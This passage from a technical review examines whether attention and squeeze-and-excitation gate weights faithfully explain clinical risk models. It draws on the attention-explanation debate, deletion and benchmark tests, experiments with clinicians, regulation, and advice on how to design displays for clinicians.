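with standardised values. After training on these outcomes, the modeller counts how often the two measurements have the highest gates among the 16. A random ranking would put both on top once in 120 patients. The model must first predict about as well as the formula allows, because the formula determines the outcomes and not what the network learned. If the network used a close correlate of albumin instead, faithful weights would point to that correlate.

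### The dispute over attention

Language researchers often display attention weights as a heat map over the words of a text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether such maps explain predictions, starting from two premises:

- Attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients or the change in output when a word is left out.
- Different weights should lead to different predictions. If they do not, they are equally plausible as explanations.

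Their main model was a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a list of numbers for each word. The model makes its prediction from an average of these lists, with softmax weights determining how much each one counts. Two of the tasks used hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, one to detect diabetes and the other to tell acute from chronic anaemia.

On these two tasks, the average τ between attention weights and gradients was between 0.38 and 0.47 for the recurrent network, so the two rankings put roughly 70% of word pairs in the same order. For a simpler network that processes each word separately, τ was between 0.68 and 0.81. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network lowers the agreement because its numbers at one word can carry information from all the others. A high weight on "fatigue" may therefore reflect something elsewhere in the summary.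 However, the simpler network's higher τ is partly due to how they computed the gradients. They held the attention weights fixed, which makes a word's gradient in that network equal to its weight times a factor that depends on the word.

To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace permuted the weights and also searched, for each text, for the most different weights that changed the output by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the trained weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones "was", yet the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. They found very different alternatives for many texts in every dataset. Patients with diabetes were an exception, since permuting the weights changed their predictions considerably. Jain and Wallace attributed this to a few words that identify the diagnosis almost by themselves.

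Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the results on correlation but dispute the second premise. They argue that a trained part of the model computes the attention weights from the text, so the weights can't be chosen freely. Jain and Wallace bypassed that part and chose new weights for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention may provide one explanation among several, so finding another does not make it false.

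The small clinical model supports their point about free choice. Gates of 0.54, 0.85 and 0.40 for albumin, urea and chloride give the same risk as the original 0.60, 0.50 and 0.95, although urea now ranks first and chloride last. Such combinations are easy to find with three gates and a single output. A trained block that could produce them for every patient would be more troubling.

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. On the diabetes task, the two networks' predictions differed by only 0.015 on average, while their weights differed by 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. The differences in weights were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found when they treated each text separately.

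They then checked whether the alternative weights carried any information about the words. They imposed each set of weights on a simple network that processes each word separately, and trained it on the task. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Task | Original network, trained weights | Original network, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, trained weights | Simple network, alternative weights |
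|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The trained weights helped the simple network in every task, so they do identify useful words. The alternative weights worked much less well in three tasks but equally well for anaemia, where they also differed less from the originals. This is good evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they explain a particular prediction, because a weight can mark a word as generally useful even if the original network's prediction depended on something else in that text.

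The comparison with equal weights is the easiest part to apply to clinical models. On two news tasks, equal weights lowered the original network's score by less than one point, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". AdaCare's results on kidney patients raise the same doubt because they do not show that the gates improved the predictions.

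They also retrained the original network with eight seeds. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between seeds that the alternative weights Jain and Wallace found looked less unusual. This weakens Jain and Wallace's argument against attention, but it is still a problem for a hospital that wants to display the weights of the one model it has trained, because another seed might have produced different weights.

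The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest, as both found that a model can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter urge caution about looking for a single faithful explanation of a model, and consider attention easier to defend as a plausible explanation. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not ground truth and that irrelevant words may lower τ.

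### Tests inside the attention layer

Neither paper separates the attention layer from the network before it. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, did so by setting attention weights to zero in trained text classifiers. They rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one so that the layer's output would not shrink to a size that did not occur in training. They tested only whether the weights meet a minimal requirement, which is to show which of the layer's own inputs matter.

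Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in the main models, which weight about ten sentences or fewer per text on most datasets, removing the top item left the chosen category unchanged for at least 85% of texts. The researchers then removed items in ranked order, highest first, until the category changed. Attention rankings often needed fewer removals than random ones, but gradient rankings did better still. In 10 of 16 models with an encoder (a part that mixes information between words), the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. Attention weights therefore contain some information about importance, but gradients give a better ranking when a modeller can compute them.

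Small differences between weights may be meaningless. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) compared attention with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. They grouped the layer's inputs by attention rank and estimated the mutual information between each group and the output. For a recurrent encoder with one common form of attention, the two rankings consistently agreed, except where the weights were nearly equal. This is a particular concern for sigmoid gates, which can all be high at once. If three gates are 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91, their order probably means nothing. However, the study used averages over many texts, and an input can be informative about the output without the model using it.

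### The replication on clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the experiments on doctors' and nurses' notes. Three tasks used intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, and two used 7,174 hip or knee surgery patients from Massachusetts General Hospital. The notes averaged about 2,600 to 3,900 words per patient.

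In a new test, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the words in the notes and used the absolute value of each word's coefficient as its importance. They then put these values through a softmax and used them in place of the trained attention weights, without retraining the network. The τ columns compare attention with gradients, and any range covers patients with and without the outcome.

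| Task | τ, recurrent network | τ, word-by-word network | AUROC, no attention | AUROC, trained attention | AUROC, substituted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.37–0.38 | 0.64–0.65 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Death within a year | 0.33–0.35 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Complications of knee surgery | 0.38–0.49 | 0.60–0.65 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Complications of hip surgery | 0.24–0.33 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
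| Which of 25 conditions the patient has | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Attention raised the recurrent network's AUROC by 8 to 13 points, to the level of the logistic regression, but the attention weights agreed only weakly with the gradients. A τ of 0.24 means the two rankings order 62% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Long notes full of irrelevant words may lower τ, but they cannot fully explain the low value, because the word-by-word network reached 0.55 to 0.89 on the same notes.

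Permuting the attention weights, or replacing them with different weights found by search, barely changed the prediction for a large majority of patients. In one example, very different weights moved the predicted probability from 0.694 to 0.699. Jain and colleagues conclude that attention weights over clinical notes should not be treated as explanations of predictions.

The substitution test is weaker evidence than the study suggests. Performance hardly changed for the surgical tasks, but the AUROC fell by 3 points for death and by 5 for the 25 conditions, where the AUPRC also dropped from 0.58 to 0.48. On those tasks, the substitutes could not match the trained weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections to choosing weights separately for each patient also apply to the weights this study found by search. The weak correlations are harder to dismiss, and they appeared in all five tasks.

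### A benchmark on MIMIC-IV

Attention does better when a method combines it with gradients. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, tested six explanation methods on three tasks from MIMIC-IV, a newer hospital database: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. They used three models, namely StageNet (a recurrent network for patient records), a version of it with an added attention layer, and a transformer. They explained about 1,000 randomly selected records, and scored each method by

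comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

The dialysis patient with scores of 0.30 and 0.05 would get 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285. The table shows the number of model-task pairs in which each method beat a random ranking and integrated gradients.

| Method | How it works | Beat random | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | Weights the attention maps by their gradients | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
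| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a baseline and the patient | 9 of 9 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | Estimates each feature's average effect over combinations of the other features | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | Corrects gradients for compensation between parts of a network | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | Compares the network's internal values with those for a baseline | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | Fits a linear model to outputs for altered copies of the record | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

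Gradient-weighted attention was tested in only six pairings because it requires attention layers, which only two of the models have. LIME, a popular method, did worse than the random ranking in three of its nine pairings, which a benchmark without a random ranking would have missed. The methods also differed greatly in speed. Explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME, while gradient-weighted attention ran about 15 times as fast as integrated gradients.

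There is fairly strong evidence that integrated gradients beats chance, but only weak evidence that gradient-weighted attention beats integrated gradients. If the two methods were equally good, gradient-weighted attention would still win at least four of the six pairings about a third of the time. One of the pairings also involved a poor model, a transformer that predicted length of stay with 24% accuracy, compared with 59% for StageNet.

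Fan and colleagues conclude that attention is an efficient and faithful tool "when leveraged properly", but they did not test raw attention weights or raw gate weights. Their result supports multiplying a weight by the output's sensitivity to it, which is close to calculating a contribution, but it does not support showing physicians the weight alone.

### Masking the top variables in CVTA

One recent clinical model did pass a test of its raw attention weights. *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) predicts a patient's next measurements from each variable's latest value, its recent trend and the time since staff last measured it. Softmax weights show how much each prediction draws on each variable.

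One study used intensive-care data with 37 variables. It set the three highest weights for each prediction to zero, rescaled the others and measured the change in mean squared error. The error rose by 0.0417 from about 0.0023, whereas removing the three lowest weights changed it by about −0.00001. The effect of removing the three highest varied between variables, with the error rising about 4.5-fold for creatinine and less than twofold for lactate.

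Joshi and Hauskrecht take this as evidence that the weights are faithful. It does show that the model depends on the variables with the highest weights, but the comparison is a weak test. A variable with a softmax weight near zero adds almost nothing to the average, so removing the bottom three could hardly have had an effect. They did not test removing three random variables or the top three by gradient.

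Rescaling the remaining weights may also exaggerate how much the prediction worsens when the top weights are removed. In the example of a patient with high creatinine, the top three weights add up to 0.91. Removing them multiplies all the others by about 11, which may produce a combination of weights that never occurred in training. The model also adds the variable's last value separately, so attention explains only the predicted change from that value, much as a gate in a residual unit controls only the correction.

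### Squeeze-and-excitation gates

All of these tests concern softmax attention or gradient-based methods, but *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) gives a reason to expect similar results for gates. It argues that attention over a single text works as a gating unit, so its weights do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. If that is right, the attention weights that failed in text classification were acting as gates. The argument fits gates on learned channels better than gates on named measurements, because a gate that multiplies the albumin value directly avoids the mixing that Jain and Wallace blamed.

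The tests need little adaptation. *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018) used gradients to examine how strongly a language model's decisions respond to its attention and to the gates of its recurrent layers. A modeller can calculate the same gradients for a squeeze-and-excitation block.

The medical evidence on the block itself is indirect. In *A survey on attention mechanisms for medical applications*, Gonçalves and colleagues compared saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the prediction, for networks with and without squeeze-and-excitation or CBAM. They used DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation to map example retinal, skin lesion and chest X-ray images. If attention helped a network concentrate on the relevant features, the coloured pixels should have been less scattered, but the researchers saw no such pattern. Switching between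 ResNet and DenseNet changed the maps more than adding attention did.

This result is evidence against the claim that adding the block makes a network easier to interpret. It doesn't show whether the gate weights are faithful, because the maps come from separate methods and the researchers did not examine the gates. They also judged only a few images by eye and acknowledge that the assessment is highly subjective, since nobody knows what a correct map would look like.

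TALON comes closer to a direct test by bypassing a gate in a breast MRI network. But this only shows how much predictions across a whole group depend on the gate, and with 21 patients even that was uncertain. None of these studies permuted the gates of a squeeze-and-excitation block or removed measurements in order of their gate weights, so they don't establish whether raw gate weights faithfully explain predictions.

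Channel pruning would be another direct test. Pruning deletes channels from a trained network to make it smaller, and Hu, Shen and Sun suggested that the block's gate values might help to choose which ones to delete. A modeller would average each channel's gate over many patients, delete the 20% of channels with the lowest averages and measure how much the predictions change. The modeller would then compare this change with the changes from deleting a random 20% and from deleting the 20% that contribute least.

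Ranking channels by gate could prune them in the wrong order. In the earlier four-channel example, it would delete channel 2, which carried a signal, before channel 4, which was empty but had a higher gate. Even if pruning by gate worked well, it would be evidence of which channels the network can generally do without, not of why one patient's risk is high.

The deletion test is the better place to start for gates on named measurements, and much of the software already exists. Fan and colleagues released their benchmark through PyHealth, which also contains AdaCare. Once AdaCare's code returns the gate weights, a modeller can add them to the benchmark as another ranking to compare with integrated gradients and the random order.

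## Showing the weights to clinicians and judging whether they help

A list of weights can pass every test in the previous section and still be useless to a physician, or even harmful. Suppose the list faithfully ranks albumin first for a dialysis patient whose physician already knows that the patient's albumin is low. The list adds nothing, but seeing a familiar risk factor may make the physician more confident in a risk estimate that is wrong. A display's usefulness depends on what clinicians are supposed to do with it, and only experiments with clinicians can show whether they do it.

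### Four purposes and the evidence for each

| Purpose | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a wrong prediction | The top measurement is an obvious laboratory error, so the physician disregards the risk | Clinicians reject more wrong predictions without rejecting more right ones |
| Directing attention to a problem | A large contribution from C-reactive protein prompts a search for infection | Clinicians find the problem sooner or more often than with the risk alone |
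| Suggesting a hypothesis | AdaCare gave chloride high weights in patients who died of infection | The link recurs in other models and other patients, and a study of causes confirms it |
| Raising trust | The physician accepts a risk because the reasons look familiar | Clinicians rely more on right predictions and less on wrong ones |

The first and last purposes can conflict. Suppose a display raises the share of predictions that clinicians accept by ten percentage points, for right and wrong predictions alike. If 80 of 100 predictions are right, they accept eight more right ones and two more wrong ones. In a study, their decisions would look better overall, even though they caught fewer errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, therefore sets calibrated reliance as the goal, meaning that clinicians can tell when to trust, verify or reject a system.

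Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded:** real users do the real task. Kidney specialists might choose treatments with and without the weights, and the researchers would compare their decisions.
- **Human-grounded:** people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation.
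- **Functionally grounded:** no users take part, and a formal measure takes their place. The deletion test is of this kind.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that an explanation has to reflect the model accurately and that this accuracy has to improve people's understanding. The first does not guarantee the second, and the deletion test checks only the first. To study the second, the paper varies how correct the explanations are and measures how well people can predict the model's output.

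Ma and colleagues call their review by 12 kidney practitioners application-grounded. The practitioners were real experts, but they rated their agreement with a list, which is not a clinical task. The review therefore could not show whether the weights would help anyone catch an error or find an infection.

### What agreement with experts measures

When experts rate an explanation, they compare it with medical knowledge rather than with the model's calculation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) unintentionally shows how much the two can differ. Its network recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. A separate method replaces parts of a patient's record, measures how the recommended dose changes, and fits a regression whose coefficients are taken as the contributions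 of single measurements and pairs of measurements.

The researchers then added penalties that pushed these coefficients to agree with medical knowledge. For one patient, the original method assigned a negative contribution to the combination of a reduced insulin dose and rising blood glucose. The final version made it positive, as physicians would expect. Across 40 cases, the explanation's top ten features included 80.6% of those the experts considered most influential, up from 58.6%.

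These penalties apply to the explanation, not the dosing network. If the network did respond the wrong way to that combination, the original explanation was a useful warning that the final version hid. The same doubt applies to past insulin doses. Integrated gradients and SHAP both ranked them high, which He and colleagues saw as a conflict with medical knowledge. But past doses were also influential in a separate test that shuffled the network's inputs, so the network may rely on them.

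In *Are Artificial Intelligence Models Listening Like Cardiologists?*, Alrabie and Barnawi (2025) measured agreement between networks and cardiologists without asking for ratings. They trained image networks on spectrograms of heart sounds, which show a sound's frequencies over time, to classify heartbeats as normal, systolic murmur, diastolic murmur or both murmurs. Experts had marked when each phase of the heartbeat began and ended, so the researchers could check whether a network that detected a systolic murmur was using the sound from systole, the phase in which cardiologists would hear it.

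They located the influential region with Grad-CAM, which weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the predicted class's score, adds up the channels and keeps the positive values as a heat map. For each network, they took ten correctly classified heartbeats per class. They drew one box around the influential region and another around the relevant phase, then divided the boxes' overlap by their combined area. The table gives the average percentage for three of the six networks.

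| Network | No attention | Squeeze-and-excitation | Multi-head attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7 | 73.7 | 82.0 |
| VGG-19 | 66.9 | 85.1 | 80.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.7 | 85.2 | 94.5 |

Squeeze-and-excitation greatly increased VGG-19's overlap with the cardiologists' phases but slightly reduced the overlap for the other two networks. Multi-head attention, which runs several softmax attention calculations in parallel, increased the overlap for all three. That version also added random noise and batch normalisation, so the attention may not account for all of the increase. The accuracy differences were tiny. ResNet-50 reached 95.95% without attention, 95.27% with squeeze-and-excitation and 97.3% with multi-head attention, or 142, 141 and 144 correct answers out of 148.

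Alrabie and Barnawi interpret low overlap as a sign that a network is not using medically meaningful parts of the signal. It could also mean that Grad-CAM is poor at locating the parts that influenced the prediction. High overlap is evidence of plausibility, but the network could still be responding to background noise during systole. The study does not test the gates, because Grad-CAM takes its channel weights from gradients rather than from the gates.

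Even a faithful explanation does not show what treatment would do. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a pneumonia model in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death because patients with asthma had gone straight to intensive care, which had lowered their risk. An explanation that cited asthma would be faithful to the model, but a hospital that treated these patients as low-risk would endanger them. *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a 2026 review on heart damage from cancer drugs, likewise warns that a feature with a high SHAP value influences the model but may not cause the outcome.

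The same applies to albumin. Inflammation can lower a patient's albumin and also raise the risk of death. An albumin infusion would raise the measured value and lower the predicted risk, but the inflammation would remain. The small model's 36% risk with average albumin is an estimate for someone whose albumin was average to begin with, not for this patient after an infusion.

### Experiments with clinicians

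In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. A randomly chosen 226 participants also received image-based explanations.

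The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points has a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have helped somewhat or not at all. Even at the top of that interval, clinicians would have done better with no AI. Clinicians therefore cannot rely on explanations of this kind to protect patients from a biased model. Lists of laboratory values might work better than images, because a physician can check each value, but this experiment did not test them.

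The insulin study did use patient records. Eight clinicians chose doses for the same 40 cases three times, at least a week apart: first alone, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. He and colleagues measured how far the clinicians' choices were from doses set by three specialists. Choices made with the dose and explanation were significantly closer than those made alone, but not significantly closer than those made with the recommended dose only. The order was also fixed, so clinicians had already seen each case twice before they saw the explanation. Their average confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49.

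In a third comparison, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans under the same three conditions. The study is one of 51 in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026).

| Experiment | Clinicians | Measure | No AI | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, standard model | 457 | Accuracy (%) | 73.0 | 75.9 | 77.4 |
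| Respiratory failure, biased model | 457 | Accuracy (%) | 73.0 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Insulin dose | 8 | Average error (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Brain MRI | 35 | Accuracy (%) | 82.5 | 87.7 | 88.5 |

Results were slightly better with the explanation in every row, but the gains over AI alone were not significant for the biased model, the insulin doses or the MRI scans. The explanation may help a little, but in the two larger experiments the prediction itself mattered far more.

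He and colleagues also tested false explanations by shuffling the contributions among the features in ten cases without telling the clinicians. The system's benefit, which they scored from accuracy and confidence together, shrank and sometimes became harm, especially for junior doctors. So clinicians do react to explanations, but experts had checked that these shuffled ones did not match any plausible clinical situation. Explanations that look sensible but do not reflect the model are more dangerous, and their effect remains untested.

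Clinicians may also catch errors without using the explanation. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, placed 38 physicians in a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin, a nurse and a patient chart. The physicians chose drug doses for patients with sepsis, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their choice. The researchers wrote all six recommendations themselves and made two of them dangerous. Next to each recommendation, a screen showed four kinds of explanation, including the five most important features.

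The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of them, recorded 37% more fixations on unsafe recommendations than on safe ones, but no more fixations on the explanations when the recommendation was unsafe. The physicians had already assessed the patient and chosen their own doses, so they could recognise an extreme recommendation by comparing it with their choice. Every recommendation came with explanations, so the experiment can't show whether removing them would have made a difference. The unsafe doses were extreme, so the experiment also provides little evidence about subtle errors.

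Other studies measure whether clinicians follow the advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products in six written cases. They accepted the system's advice more often when it came with a clinical explanation than with SHAP values or no explanation. Greater acceptance is useful when the advice is known to be good but harms patients when the advice is wrong, so acceptance alone cannot show that an explanation helps.

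A 2026 experiment on skin diseases suggests that the effect of AI assistance depends on the user's expertise. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, people without medical training trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, while incorrect assistance did not mislead primary care providers. Digital Health Insights reports that the providers' accuracy improved by 17.7% with these explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

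The review by Ud Din and colleagues shows how much the conclusion depends on which outcome a study measures. The counts in the table include only studies that measured the outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence rose | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions improved | 34 | 23 |
| Clinicians found it useful | 22 | 20 |
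| It reduced uncritical acceptance of errors | 6 | 2 |

The count for decisions is probably too favourable because it includes the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5%, nearly all of which came from the prediction rather than the explanation. In the only real-time deployment among the stronger studies, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses. Most of the evidence is weak, since the median study had ten clinicians and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

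The safety results are the most worrying. In one study, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that researchers had deliberately made wrong. In another, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. Both studies with positive results used displays designed to make clinicians stop and think, one by adding deliberate friction and the other by presenting contrasting explanations. A list of weights lacks such a feature unless the designer adds one.

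None of these experiments used squeeze-and-excitation gates. A suitable trial would randomly assign clinicians to see the predicted risk alone, with gate weights, with signed contributions, or with plausible but unfaithful weights. It would include enough wrong predictions to measure how often clinicians accept them. To detect a fall in the acceptance rate from 60% to 50% with 80% power, each group would need about 385 judgements of wrong predictions, and more in practice because judgements by the same clinician tend to be alike.

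### The dispute over explanation in healthcare

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues that hospitals should not need separate explanations. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler one must be wrong for some patients, and the physician cannot tell which. Rudin adds that when the data have meaningful named features, a model that people can read directly is often as accurate as a complex one.

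The evidence on patient records only partly supports this. In the Dutch general practice data, logistic regression matched the best network at predicting dementia but was clearly worse at predicting death. Physicians can also misread a readable model, as the asthma example shows, although they can at least see the rule. Squeeze-and-excitation does not meet Rudin's standard because only the gates are readable, not the network that computes and uses them.

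Researchers often use the term "interpretable" loosely. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* cites Rudin's preference for interpretable models over post-hoc explanations, but explains its own predictions with SHAP, a post-hoc method.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current methods can justify individual decisions. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray mattered but not what the model found there, so the physician assumes whatever seems reasonable. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on thorough validation in varied groups of patients. Doctors already accept drugs whose mechanisms they only partly understand, provided that trials show the drugs work.

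Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of these systems. A trial measures average performance in past patients, but a physician has to decide whether to follow the model for a particular patient, who may be an exception. Without any explanation of the prediction, the physician can only accept or reject it.

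This is a good reason to want explanations, but it does not show that the existing ones work. Jabbour and colleagues directly tested whether clinicians can use them to spot a misleading model, and the result favours Ghassemi and colleagues' view. Fan and colleagues, who cite Cinà's paper, set a lower standard. They say explanations may not always offer useful insights but must at least identify what influences the output.

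The two sides disagree less about developers using explanations. Ghassemi and colleagues accept them for troubleshooting and auditing a model. For example, integrated gradients helped developers find a fault in DeepAKI, which relied on whether staff had recorded urine output. The developers could take the time to investigate and could retrain the model, but a physician at the bedside can do neither. Gate weights on named measurements are therefore easier to justify as a tool for developers than as a bedside display.

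### What the rules ask

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires medical AI to display feature weights. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee such a system must also be able to recognise the risk of relying on it too much. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

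The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions based solely on automated processing. According to He and colleagues, the law requires an interpretation of algorithmic decisions before patient care. This description is too broad, because a clinician usually makes the final decision.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. Developers of models that use patient records therefore have a reason to show how a prediction arose, but gate weights would be a poor basis for review if they do not reflect the prediction.

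### What a display should carry

Signed contributions should replace the gate weights. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) lists factors that raise the risk separately from factors that lower it. Each list includes only factors whose contribution is at least 20% of the largest in that list. For the patient in the small model, only albumin would remain, because urea's contribution is 16% of albumin's and chloride's is 2%.

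Each contribution should appear next to the measured value, with its date and unit. Heart specialists interviewed in 2026 for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* also asked for normal ranges and trends. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, intensive-care clinicians compared three displays that included time and judged a heat map of SHAP values the most useful. These preferences can guide layout, but they do not show whether a display helps. The heart specialists liked SHAP partly because it matched their expectations, so their preference again partly reflects plausibility.

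The display should also show how uncertain the predicted risk is. *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Prediction of Post-TIPS Outcomes*, a 2026 review of models for patients who have had a liver procedure, recommends combining explanations with evidence of calibration, uncertainty intervals and explicit thresholds for action. The display should give a range for each contribution too. If urea raises the predicted risk in some of five retrained models and lowers it in others, the display should not show a separate contribution for urea.

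Finally, the physician should be able to see whether the ranking passed a faithfulness test. An entry for the invented patient could look like this, with made-up ranges and test results:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk of death within 12 months | 58% (49–66% across five retrained models) |
| Raises the risk | Albumin 29 g/L on 3 July, down from 35 in March; normal 35–50. Multiplies the odds by 2.6 (2.0–3.1) |
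| Lowers the risk | No large contribution |
| Check for this patient | With average albumin, the model would give 36% |
| Faithfulness test | Removing the top measurement changed the risk by 12 points on average; removing a random one changed it by 4 |
| Limit | Describes the model's calculation, not the effect of treating albumin |

The last two rows could sit behind a link, since they are the same for every patient and a crowded screen has drawbacks. In the breast cancer study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, the simplest display worked better than the more detailed ones. If the ranking does no better than a random order in the faithfulness test, the hospital should leave it out and show only the risk, its uncertainty and the measured values.
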